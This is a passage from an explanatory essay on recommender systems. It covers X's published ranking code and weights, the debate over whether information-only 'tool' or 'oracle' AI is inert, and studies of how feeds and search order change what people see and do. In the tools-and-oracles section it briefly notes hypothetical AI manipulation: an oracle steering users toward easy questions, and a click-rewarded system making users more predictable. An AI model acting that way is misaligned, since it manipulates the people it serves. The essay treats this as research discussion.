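# Recommender systems as information-only systems that reshape their users

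## How recommenders work and the claim that information-only AI is inert

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, usually by predicting how the user will respond to each one. Such systems produce YouTube's suggested videos, Amazon's product suggestions and the main feeds of Facebook, TikTok and X. The research goes back to the 1990s, when projects such as GroupLens predicted the ratings that readers would give to articles on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. Because few people bother to rate things, platforms came to rely on engagement, meaning responses they could record without asking, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent.

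A recommender is an information-only system, meaning that it can act on the world only by showing information to people. That makes it a useful test case for an old argument in AI safety that an AI confined to giving information is inert. According to this argument, such an AI has no effects of its own because people decide what to do with the information. Most discussion of the argument has concerned hypothetical machines, but recommenders already have an enormous number of users, and researchers can run experiments on them.

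### One request to a feed

X, formerly Twitter, publishes the code behind its For You feed, the default screen when a user opens the app. A release in August 2026 made the public code roughly 10 to 15 times larger, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The release also included, for the first time in this version of the system, the actual numbers used to rank posts.

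When someone opens the app, the system fetches their recent likes, replies and other responses, plus the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts from two main sources, which X (2026) describes in the notes that accompany the code. A component named Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies the ones from followed accounts. A component named Phoenix searches posts from other accounts. It converts the user's history into a long list of numbers and each post into a list of the same length, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and adds up the products. A high total marks the post as a likely match. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the person has already seen, and posts by authors they have blocked or muted. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the August code, puts the resulting pool at a few thousand posts.

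Next, a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots, here adapted from X's sister product Grok) predicts about sixty quantities for each candidate post, including how likely the viewer is to like, reply to, repost or report it, copy its link, or follow or mute its author. It makes these predictions for each post independently of the other candidates.

A weighted sum then turns those predictions into one number:

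score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + … + wₙ × P(action n)

Each P is the predicted probability that the viewer takes the action if the feed shows the post. Each w is a weight, positive for responses X wants and negative for those it doesn't. The model learns the probabilities from data, while X's staff can edit the weights in a configuration file. Together, the probabilities and weights make up the ranking objective, which the recommender uses to score and order items.

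Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), listed X's August weights. A like carried 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5, a copied link 20, "not interested" −43.2 and a report −234. X's developers added a comment to the code explaining that the weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, not counts of other people's actions. People had divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The average chance of a report is also less than a thousandth of the chance of a like, so a report needs a huge weight to affect the score at all.

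The weights keep moving. By early December, according to Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of the latest code, a like had risen to 0.708 and "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72 in four steps. That second change is enough to turn a feed upside down. Take three posts with invented probabilities, keep the like at 0.708 and the reply at 5, and alter only the weight on "not interested":

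| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P("not interested") | Score at −43.2 | Score at −55.72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument about a tax bill | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.010 | 0.168 | 0.042 |
| Question about moving house | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.006 | 0.140 | 0.065 |
| Photograph of a lighthouse | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.112 | 0.087 |

The first score in the top row is 0.708 × 0.07 + 5 × 0.11 − 43.2 × 0.010, or about 0.168. With the August weight, the tax argument ranks first and the lighthouse last. With the December weight, the order reverses, even though the posts, the viewer and the model's predictions are the same.

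X adjusts the scores before sorting posts by them. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and later ones keep less, but never below 25%. Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75%. X may raise one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth or sixteenth place, and it also spreads out posts that resemble one another. The system selects 50 posts, runs a last check for spam, violence and other restricted material, and shows about 35.

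Then the person scrolls, and the system records what they do. This record joins the history that the system reads at the next request, so a burst of replies about tax policy can change the candidates soon afterwards. It can also serve as training data. The published code includes the program that trains Phoenix, adjusting the model until its predicted probabilities fit the recorded responses. One person's reaction therefore affects other people's feeds, chiefly those of people who behave similarly, as Antipov reports from the comments in the code. The record holds responses only to posts the feed showed, so the system has no responses to learn from for posts it never showed.

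The published code shows only part of how X selects posts. Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, warned that it is less transparent than it looks. He said the code of earlier versions openly showed a preference for posts by Elon Musk, X's owner, but a learned model now controls the selection. Mick also found that the public code lacks the final switch for one of the December changes, a penalty on posts that fish for replies. The objective also changes over time. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, an analysis of the company's 2023 release, observed that platforms change their weights often. In October 2026 Musk described new models for predicting how long people look at a post and whether they read to the end, but X had not explained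 how much these would count beside the existing signals, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

### Information chosen for its effect

The only output of that process is a list of posts on a screen. The ranker can't write a reply or like a post on a user's behalf. The company that runs it does other things, such as suspending accounts and selling advertisements, but the recommender itself only selects and orders posts, and in that sense it is an information-only system.

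Unlike a train timetable, a feed's score for a post depends on how the viewer is predicted to react. Let Y be 1 if the viewer takes a given action after seeing the post and 0 if they don't. The average value of Y is the probability of that action, so the score, a weighted sum of these probabilities, equals the expected weighted sum of the viewer's actions. Sorting by score therefore ranks posts by the viewer's predicted reaction, with X's weights setting how much each kind of reaction counts.

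For most of the terms, a predicted reaction is nearly the same as a predicted effect. Nobody can like a post they have never come across, so the chance of a like when the feed shows the post is roughly the increase that showing it causes. This is less clear for follows, because the viewer might have followed the author anyway.

These predicted effects concern only how the viewer handles one post, mostly within seconds or minutes of seeing it. The formula has no term for what the viewer will believe afterwards or want next month. A ranking chosen for its effect on clicks might still change those things as a by-product, but the formula doesn't show whether it does.

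### Tools and oracles

The inertness claim grew out of a dispute about how to build very capable AI. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an AI safety group now named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for neglecting the distinction between a tool and an agent. His example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than a person can but has no "utility" that it seeks to maximize. *Tool AI*, a short reference entry on the idea, explains that the software presents its route to the user, who can take it or ignore it. Karnofsky thought that people could use almost any software in this "tool mode". For example, Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could display its best candidate answers with a score beside each.

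In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a close relative, the oracle, which is an AI that only answers questions. He did not think oracles were inert, and Gwern (2016) lists several of his worries in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. An oracle might use its answers to manipulate users into asking easy, useless questions. It might change the world to make it easier to predict. Even a perfectly safe oracle could fall into the hands of someone with bad intentions.

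Byrnes (2019) gave the fullest defence of the oracle in *In defense of oracle ("tool") AI research*. Gwern had argued that even if somebody built a safe oracle, economic pressure would push others to build agents, which can do more and do it faster. Byrnes replied that people will have to agree to stop somewhere anyway, and that oracles are a good place to stop because the rule is simple: "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen." (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human breadth of ability or more.) An outside auditor has at least some chance of checking compliance with that rule, whereas a limit on an agent's impact would be blurry and very hard to enforce. When a reader asked about Siri, Byrnes counted an assistant that can telephone a hospital as an agent, but not one that only reports the weather.

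Any feed would pass the pixel rule. But Byrnes attached the condition that the oracle always gives honest and non-manipulative answers, and he presented the whole argument with low confidence. In 2022 he added a note that the post contains errors and no longer reflects his thinking. The bare claim that information-only AI is inert is therefore stronger than anything Byrnes defended, and Bostrom plainly rejected it. It persists more as an intuition that advisory systems are the safe option. Something like that intuition helps explain the appeal of newer proposals such as Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict without pursuing goals.

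One commenter objected to the pixel rule, arguing that an oracle that may change nothing except pixels can do nothing at all, because its output also changes "the synaptic firings of the person reading the monitor". Byrnes replied that the post assumed somebody had already solved the problem of manipulative answers. The two were arguing about different things, which is easy to do because "inert" has at least three possible meanings here.

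**The human-gate version** is that the system has no effect unless a human acts. Google Maps doesn't steer the car, and if every driver ignored it, traffic would flow as before. This version requires that somewhere between the output and the outcome there is a person who could have done otherwise. It leaves open how much the output influenced that person, and whether merely reading a screen counts as acting.

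**The unchanged-user version** is that the system changes what users know but not the judgement and preferences they use to decide. The driver learns that the bridge is closed and picks another road, but still wants to reach the same place and weighs speed against scenery in the same way.

**The no-steering version** of the claim is that the system does not select its outputs to bring about some state of the world. Karnofsky conceded that one could fit a utility function to what Google Maps does. A reader in *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, described such a goal as arranging the pixels on the user's screen to represent the shortest route, with near-total indifference to everything else. A recommender's goal is harder to describe because its score refers to what a person will do, and Stuart Russell has argued that a system rewarded for clicks can gain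 by making its users more predictable.

One version of the claim can be true while another is false. A road sign accidentally turned the wrong way isn't steering drivers toward any goal, but it leaves them with a false belief. A salesman may try hard to steer a customer without changing the customer's tastes, and whether or not those tastes change, no money moves until the customer pays. The versions also require different evidence. To test the unchanged-user version, researchers have to vary what people see and then measure whether the people change. The no-steering version depends on how the system picks its outputs, which a survey of users can't reveal by itself.

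### Measuring a change in a person

A claim that a feed changes its users could refer to their behaviour, beliefs, attitudes or preferences. Behaviour is what a person does, such as clicking, following an account or voting. A belief is something the person takes to be true, for instance that crime rose last year. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation, such as warmth toward a political party, and a preference is a ranking of options, such as wanting local news more than celebrity news. A feed could change one of these without changing the others. For example, someone may click on more crime stories this month because the feed offers more of them, even if their opinions about crime and their interest in reading about it have not changed.

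Preferences are the hardest of the four to observe. Revealed preference is what a person's behaviour suggests they want, and stated preference is what they say they want when asked. A user might watch celebrity clips until midnight but say in a survey that they would rather see fewer. A ranking based on watch time takes only the revealed preference into account.

To learn whether a feed caused a change, researchers prefer a randomized experiment. Chance alone decides who gets which version of the feed, so on average the groups differ only in the feed and its effects. A holdout is a randomly chosen group of users from whom a platform withholds a feature to measure its effect. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that X's code contains a similar but finer-grained mechanism, which can assign each pairing of a post and a viewer to one of a hundred fixed buckets and withhold the post in some of them,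 though by default it withholds none.

Studies measure attitudes on different scales, so they often report an effect size in standard deviations, which is the difference between the group averages divided by the typical spread of people's answers. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution to about the 54th percentile.

Finally, people don't always stick with the feed an experiment assigns them. An intention-to-treat estimate compares everyone assigned to one feed with everyone assigned to the other, whether or not they stuck with it. If half the people assigned to a new feed switch straight back, and the feed shifts only those who stay, by 0.1 standard deviations, the estimate will be 0.05.

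## How ranking changes what people see

A feed has to change what people see before it can change their behaviour or opinions. When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users worldwide on the old reverse-chronological feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The company wanted a baseline for checking its own ranking, but this holdout group also made it possible to measure how ranking changed what people saw. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena et al., 2021) compared the holdout with a random sample of 4% of users who had the ranked feed. The holdout alone contained nearly 2 million accounts active each day. All of the paper's authors worked for Twitter at the time, one as a paid consultant.

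### The amplification ratio

The comparison starts from reach, which is the number of different people who see at least one of a set of posts. A post counted as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. Amplification is how much further the posts reach in the ranked group than in the holdout. Since the ranked group was four times as large, the holdout's count has to be multiplied by four:

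amplification = (reach in ranked group ÷ (4 × reach in holdout) − 1) × 100%

Suppose that on one day 2,000 people in the holdout and 12,000 in the ranked group see a post from a certain party. The ranked group is four times as large, so 8,000 of its members would have seen one if ranking had no effect. The actual number is 50% higher, so the amplification is 50%. An amplification of 0% would mean that ranking made no difference to the party's reach, and a negative figure would mean that ranking reduced it.

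Huszár and colleagues applied this measure to 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries, using data from April to August 2020. Ranking increased the reach of every major party. One likely reason is that the ranked feed also included some posts from accounts the viewer didn't follow, such as posts a friend had liked. But in six of the seven countries, ranking increased the reach of the main right-wing party more than that of the main left-wing party. In Germany, the difference was not statistically significant.

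The gaps were widest in Canada, where ranking increased the Liberals' reach by 43% and the Conservatives' by 167%, and in the United Kingdom, where it increased Labour's reach by 112% and the Conservatives' by 176%. Comparing these increases directly overstates the gaps. Ranking multiplied the Canadian Liberals' reach by 1.43 and the Conservatives' by 2.67, so the Conservatives' relative advantage was about 87%. In the United Kingdom, the Conservatives' relative advantage was about 30%.

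Holding power doesn't explain the pattern. The Conservatives were in government in Britain and in opposition in Canada, and the results were much the same when the researchers left out senior government figures. Parties at the political extremes, such as Vox in Spain, Alternative for Germany and La France insoumise, generally gained less from ranking than moderate parties in the same country.

The results for American news were less clear, and depended partly on who rated the outlets. The researchers sorted about 100 million posts by the political slant of the outlet they linked to, using ratings from two organisations. With AllSides ratings, ranking amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and the partisan right slightly more than the partisan left. With Ad Fontes Media ratings, ranking amplified the partisan left unusually little, and most of the other categories by similar amounts.

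### Parties and politicians

The party difference disappeared when Huszár and colleagues calculated amplification for each politician separately. Some politicians gained as much as 400% in reach, while others reached fewer people than they would have on a chronological feed, and a statistical test showed no association between a politician's party and their amplification. The party and individual results can differ because reach counts each person once, even if that person sees several politicians from the same party.

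Take two imaginary parties with two politicians each. All four politicians reach 100 out of every 1,000 users on chronological feeds and 200 on ranked ones, so each has an amplification of 100%. The parties differ only in how many people on ranked feeds see both of their politicians:

| Per 1,000 users | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological: see each politician | 100 | 100 |
| Chronological: see both | 20 | 20 |
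| Chronological: see at least one | 180 | 180 |
| Ranked: see each politician | 200 | 200 |
| Ranked: see both | 130 | 40 |
| Ranked: see at least one | 270 | 360 |
| Amplification of the party | 50% | 100% |

Ranking mostly shows Party A's politicians to the same people, while it spreads Party B's across a wider audience. Party B's total reach therefore grows twice as much, even though neither of its politicians has done better than Party A's. The party and individual comparisons also weight politicians differently, since a prolific minister may supply much of a party's total reach but counts as only one among hundreds in the individual comparison.

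A candidate who suspects that the feed is burying her posts needs the individual figure, while someone who wants to know how many voters come across each party at all needs the party figure. The individual result is also weaker than it may sound, because politicians vary so much that a modest party difference could go undetected. The choice between individual and party figures comes up on other platforms too. According to *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026), attempts to measure unequal visibility differ most in their unit of analysis.

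### Why the holdout is an imperfect baseline

Random assignment would normally let researchers treat the difference between the groups as the effect of ranking. This is harder on a social network because people in the holdout follow people outside it. If ranking shows a user a speech she would otherwise have missed, and she reposts it, her followers in the holdout may see it in their chronological feeds, even though ranking helped to put it there. Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome.

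In the first example above, 2,000 people in the holdout saw the party's posts. If 400 of them saw those posts only because people with ranked feeds had shared them, only 1,600 would have seen them on a Twitter without ranking, and the amplification would be 87.5% instead of 50%. Posts that ranking pushes down can produce a similar error, because fewer people see them and share them with the holdout. Both errors make the two groups look more alike than they should. Huszár and colleagues therefore expected their figures to understate the effect of ranking, though they didn't try to correct the figures. That expectation is more reliable for each party's own figure than for the gap between two parties, because sharing may distort what the holdout sees more for one party than for the other.

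Some people in the ranked group also switched to the newest posts for a while, which probably shrinks the difference a little more because this is an intention-to-treat comparison. People in the holdout still received personalised notifications, search results and suggestions of accounts to follow, because the experiment covered only the home feed.

*The Myth of the Algorithm*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, disputes that any neutral baseline exists, because the usual baselines already contain the effects of past amplification. For example, a user who followed a commentator two years ago after finding him through a recommendation now sees him in the chronological feed too. Anyone comparing that feed with the ranked one today would count his presence there as the user's own choice.

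Twitter also kept changing the ranked feed during the experiment, using differences between the two groups to improve it, so the results altered the treatment being measured. The 2020 figures describe the ranking Twitter used that spring and summer. Since then, the company has changed its owner, name and prediction model. The weights have also changed substantially. Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that a predicted reply had a weight of 13.5 in the 2023 code and 5 in August 2026.

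When Twitter announced the findings in 2021, it said the study had established what was happening but not why. It added that "all algorithms amplify", and that amplification becomes a problem when the preferential treatment comes from how the algorithm is built rather than from how people interact with it. Those two causes are hard to separate in a system that learns its predictions from people's interactions.

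### Asking people about their own feeds

Measures of reach don't show what the extra posts are like or whether anyone wanted them. To study this, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. A browser extension copied the first ten posts from each participant's ranked feed, covering the screen so that the participant couldn't read them early. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest posts from accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated all the posts in random order.

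Each participant rated both feeds, so the researchers could subtract one average from the other for the same person on the same day. People could take part up to four times, and the final data had 1,730 completed surveys (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023 preprint). On average, 2.35 of the ten posts appeared in both feeds.

The table gives the average difference between the ranked and the chronological feed, in standard deviations:

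| What participants rated | All posts | Political posts only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship of the post | +0.24 | – |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 | – |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 | – |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 | – |
| Wanting to see posts like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

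A standard deviation here measures how much people's average ratings of their chronological feeds varied from person to person, so these are differences between whole feeds, not typical single posts. For the four rows about partisanship and the two political sides, the researchers scored every nonpolitical post as zero, so a feed could score higher on partisanship because its political posts were more extreme or because it had more of them.

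Ranked feeds left readers feeling more of every emotion the survey asked about, including happiness (0.12 standard deviations). The researchers had predicted more happiness but less anger, reasoning that pleasant feeds bring people back. When the language model GPT-4 labelled what the same posts expressed, the results were broadly similar, which makes it less likely that the readers' politics had distorted their ratings.

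The last row of the table is the most awkward for Twitter, because its internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed, which is a revealed preference for ranking. When asked, people liked the ranked posts only slightly more overall, and they liked the political ones less than those in the chronological feed. The result for political posts would be surprising if the ranking simply gave people the ones they would have picked for themselves.

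Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked posts by stated preference. For each person, they scored the roughly twenty posts that person had rated: 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want it. The ten highest-scoring posts became the new feed, with ties broken at random. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the one Twitter's ranking produced.

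This feed also had the side effect of removing posts by the reader's political opponents, which accounted for nearly all of the fall in partisanship. The fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and Twitter's. A variant that broke ties against hostile posts greatly reduced the amplification of hostility without showing readers more of their own side.

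Nobody used either simulated feed. The simulation had only about twenty posts to choose from, half of them already selected by Twitter's engagement ranking, so there may have been few civil posts from the other side to choose. It also had each reader's real answer for every post, whereas a platform would have to predict most of those answers from a small number of surveys.

### Which accounts gain

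*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same February 2023 data to examine which accounts benefited from ranking. Because most participants leaned left, the researchers matched 188 left-leaning people with 188 right-leaning ones and counted how many of the 376 had each account in their feeds. Musk's account appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 ranked ones. The Associated Press and the *New York Times* were among the accounts that lost the most visibility. Right-leaning accounts gained visibility overall, even in Democrats' feeds.

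The researchers then ran a regression, a statistical method for separating the contributions of several factors, on 2,667 accounts. Accounts that Musk had replied to or reposted gained the most, and accounts that posted more conflict-stirring material also gained. Musk had interacted with 99 right-leaning accounts, about twice as many as chance would predict. On average, 30% of a right-leaning account's posts stirred up conflict, compared with 22% for a left-leaning account and 12% for a neutral one. When the regression accounted for these and other factors, such as verification, leaning right no longer predicted a gain.

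The ranking may nonetheless have had a political tilt, since leaning left still predicted a loss of visibility relative to neutral accounts. If right-leaning accounts gained visibility partly because Musk, the platform's owner, gave them more attention, controlling for his attention removes that part of the gain from the estimate. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since Musk may have replied to some accounts because they were already prominent in his feed. Efstratiou and colleagues caution that their findings are not necessarily causal. The measure of conflict is also rough, because a language model labelled the posts and its labels agreed only moderately well with one researcher's labels for a sample of 200.

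Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2025), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, set up 120 test accounts on X and collected their For You feeds from early October to mid-November 2024, around the US presidential election. Thirty accounts followed nobody, like a new user's account. Among the 20 authors most visible to these accounts, right-leaning ones received 30.16% of the exposure and left-leaning ones 12.92%. The gap was smaller among the top 100, at 31.39% against 20.83%. Other test accounts followed ten news outlets and four political accounts from one side, and X soon recommended mostly authors with the same leaning to them.

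The audit shows the mix of posts a new user would have seen, but it can't separate the effect of ranking from the supply of popular right-leaning posts around the election, because an account that follows nobody has no chronological feed for comparison. The test accounts also never liked or clicked on anything.

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) dealt with both problems in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. They ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days from election day, with a language model playing 14 different characters and deciding which posts to like and whom to follow. Every account read both the For You feed and the chronological Following feed. The For You feed contained more toxic, polarizing, political and right-leaning posts. It did not contain significantly more left-leaning posts overall, and it showed fewer of them to right-leaning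 characters. A language model playing a character only approximates a person, and the weeks after Donald Trump's victory were unusual. But studies from 2020, 2023 and 2024 with quite different methods all found that ranking made right-leaning accounts or posts more visible. The pattern is therefore fairly well established for the platform in those years, although its cause is still unknown.

### Exposure and persuasion

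None of these studies can show that a feed changed anyone's mind. The audits that used test accounts had no human participants. Milli and colleagues came closest, because they asked participants whether each post made them feel better or worse about the two political sides. But participants answered right after reading the post, and the researchers warned that the feelings might not last. Someone can be briefly irritated at the other party without changing their opinion of it.

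Amplification is even less direct evidence about opinion. It is compatible with the unchanged-user version of the inertness claim, which allows a feed to change what people know. The extra people who saw posts by Canadian Conservatives in 2020 may have included voters whom the posts won over, committed supporters, Liberals who became more firmly Liberal, and people who scrolled past after half a second. The amplification figure would be 167% regardless of how many people were in each group.

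## How ranking changes what people do

People tend to click on whatever is at the top of a list. This alone is weak evidence that ranking affects clicks, because a good search engine or recommender puts its best items first, and those would attract more clicks in any order. To separate the effect of position from that of quality, researchers have to move the same item to a different position and compare the clicks.

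In *An engine not a camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt ran a randomized experiment on Google and Bing without the companies' help. They wrote a browser extension that hid each page of search results for about 40 milliseconds, too briefly for people to notice. During that time, the extension randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the top three results, or hid advertisements or shopping boxes. Over five months, 85 volunteers made 56,971 clicks in their ordinary searching, nearly all on Google.

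When Google's top result stayed in first place, it received 43% of the clicks. When the extension swapped it with the second result, its share fell to 24%, a loss of about 44% of its clicks. When it dropped two places, it lost more than half. Quality also mattered, since Google's first choice drew more clicks at the top than other results did when the extension moved them there. But the top result received the most clicks in every arrangement. If a ranking system learned from these clicks without correcting for position, they would appear to support each order it tried.

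The researchers recruited the volunteers personally, so the sample wasn't a cross-section of the public. But the European Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place drop in British data, as part of its case against Google's shopping service. In 2017 it fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for pushing rival comparison sites down the results while showing Google's own service in eye-catching boxes. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested a milder version of that combination on searches that normally produced a shopping box. The top result got 66% fewer clicks when it was moved down one place on a page with boxes and advertisements than when it stayed first on a page without them.

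### Performative power

The experiment was a way to estimate performative power, a concept from *Performative Power* (2022) by Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner. It is the most that a platform could change people's outcomes, on average, by switching to another version of its algorithm:

performative power = the largest value, over all a in A, of the average over q of |z₀(q) − zₐ(q)|

Here A is the set of alternative algorithms, and q is one member of the population, in this case one search. The outcome is z₀(q) under the current algorithm and zₐ(q) under alternative a. In the Google experiment, the outcome is 1 if the person clicks the original top result and 0 otherwise.

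The 19-point fall from a single swap is only a lower bound on this quantity. Google has stronger options, such as the two-place drop, in which the top result lost 27 points. Gains and losses also cancel out in an average. Suppose that over ten searches, the top result loses three clicks and gains one because of a swap. Its total falls by two, an average change of 0.2 per search, but the swap changed four outcomes, so the performative power is at least 0.4. An experiment can measure only the net change, because nobody can run the same search both with and without the swap.

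The bound also assumes that the units don't interfere with one another, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) note in *Performative Prediction*, their survey of the field. For Google, this means assuming that the arrangement of results in one search doesn't affect what the person clicks in the next. The method can't detect a lasting change in the person because it assumes there isn't one. A volunteer whose tastes stay the same all day might click on a site that comes first in the morning and skip a similar one that comes second in the afternoon. A system can therefore have large performative power even if the unchanged-user version of the inertness claim is true.

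### Search order and opinions

An older series of experiments suggests that the order of search results can also affect opinions. *A Replication of the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein and Robertson, 2016) summarizes their early findings, in which biased rankings shifted the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. These percentages are relative, so an increase from 50 to 60 supporters is a 20% shift. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) reports a 39.0% shift in a replication, one of three experiments with 3,600 participants in total.

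Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, extended the work to three topics outside elections, including fracking. They screened out people with strong opinions on the topic and had the remaining participants search for up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine. This setting favours persuasion, since the participants had weak opinions and only one source to consult. People who mostly open the top results of a biased list also read mostly one side, so the arguments themselves may have persuaded them, and the order may have affected only which arguments they read. Epstein led all of these studies, so they are weaker confirmation than independent replications would be.

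### Personalized listening and viewing

A recommender system chooses which items to show as well as where to place them. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analyses a two-week experiment on the choice of items, which Spotify ran in spring 2019 on 852,937 paying users who had never streamed a podcast. Everyone saw a shelf of ten podcasts in the same place on the app's home screen. For one group, a neural network chose the podcasts using each person's music listening and demographic details. The other group saw the podcasts most popular among people of their gender, age group and country.

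Personalization increased podcast streams by 28.90%, from about 77 to 99 per thousand users. The whole increase came from people who would otherwise not have listened to any podcast. But among those who listened, the range of categories each person streamed was 11.51% narrower with personalized recommendations. The researchers measured range with Shannon entropy, which is zero if all of a person's streams are in one category and rises as they spread more evenly over more categories. Listeners also became less alike, with a 5.96% increase in a measure of how far individuals' choices differed from the group's average.

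Personalization changed which people listened, so comparing only listeners could bias the estimate. In a later version of the paper, Holtz and colleagues estimated the effect on people who would have listened whichever shelf they saw, and found almost the same narrowing, 11.29%. A larger concern is that listeners averaged only about one and a half streams each. With so few streams, a person's score depends heavily on how many category tags each podcast has, and the researchers couldn't tell how much of the narrowing came from podcasts with fewer tags.

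*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent and much larger experiment, on 8.5 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. All the researchers worked for Netflix. One group of subscribers kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every update. The updates increased viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of different titles each person played by 1.2%. Plays moved from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles, with little change for the least popular half of the catalogue.

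Netflix viewers thus tried more titles, while Spotify listeners kept to a narrower range. These results don't conflict, because Netflix counted titles, not categories, and compared a personalized system with a slightly better one. The Netflix updates also led people to watch 1.3% more titles for at least half an hour, or to the end if the title was shorter, but the share of plays that got that far fell slightly. Some of the extra titles evidently suited people, but they may have soon abandoned others.

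### Why people choose what a recommender shows them

A recommender aims to pick things that people already like, so some of them would have chosen the same items without it. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical model of two million Netflix users to estimate how much existing taste and recommendations each contribute to what people watch. It compares the chance that someone watches a title Netflix recommends to them with the chance that an average user watches it without a recommendation. Existing taste accounted for 51.3% of the gap, and the effect that a recommendation would have on anybody accounted for 6.8%. The remaining 41.9% came from the extra effect that recommendations had on the people Netflix picked.

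The model also estimated that recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that they watch it. If all these averages held for a hypothetical film, and 1 in 1,000 average users would watch it without a recommendation, 3 in 1,000 would watch it with one. Among the people Netflix picks, about 16 in 1,000 would watch it anyway and about 30 would watch it with a recommendation. Crediting the recommender with all 30 would overstate its effect by a factor of about two. This split between viewers who would watch anyway and those added by the recommendation depends on the model's assumption that, among users and titles that look alike to the recommender, the choice of what to recommend is effectively random. The researchers checked the model against a randomized experiment and found a correlation of 0.86, but that experiment tested how viewers switch between titles, not this split.

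The recommendation led the extra 14 viewers to watch, but they may have done so for several reasons. *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search Products?* (Wan, Kumar and Li, 2023) reports a field experiment on shopping recommendations and lists three ways they can help. They may show products that shoppers value more, make a site easier to navigate, or provide more information about products. None of these requires a change in what the shopper wants. Repeated recommendations might also create a habit or a new taste. A new taste would be an induced preference shift, which is a change in what a user wants caused by what the recommender showed.

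These explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when the recommendations stop:

| Explanation | Behaviour after the recommendations stop | Choices from a list of unfamiliar items that is the same for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Easier access: the item was in front of them | Returns to its old level almost at once | Same as before |
| Better match: the item suited a taste they already had | They find fewer new items they like, but may return to old finds | Same as before |
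| Habit: repetition made the behaviour routine | Continues for a while in the same setting, then fades | Same as before, if the setting doesn't trigger the habit |
| New taste: they came to want that kind of item | They keep looking for similar items, including new ones | More items of the kind they used to see |

A lasting habit doesn't by itself show that someone's taste has changed. Someone who discovers a cookery programme through a recommendation and watches it for years may have been interested in cooking all along. The last column distinguishes a better match from a changed preference because it covers choices made without familiar favourites or the recommender's help.

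### After the recommendations stop

On Spotify, most of the effect disappeared soon after the experiment ended. During the experiment, people with personalized recommendations also streamed 10.47% more podcasts from parts of the app that the experiment didn't change. Holtz and colleagues thought this suggested that recommendations might affect preferences. But listeners could also have found a podcast on the home screen and returned to it through search or their library. The rapid fading is more consistent with easier access or a better match than with a strong new taste, at least after only two weeks of exposure.

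Spotify's later changes make the longer comparison less useful. The company briefly removed the shelf, then in late May gave everyone the personalized version, placed lower on the page. Both groups then had the same kind of recommendations, so they might have become more alike even if the original effect had lasted.

A 2022 experiment on a Chinese short-video app had effects that lasted for weeks. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a campaign to persuade people to go to bed, for which 28 celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers that it was late. For a random 10% of users, the app raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until the user had received one. In a sample of 200,000 users, 18.48% of those assigned to the campaign received a clip, compared with 2.26% of the others.

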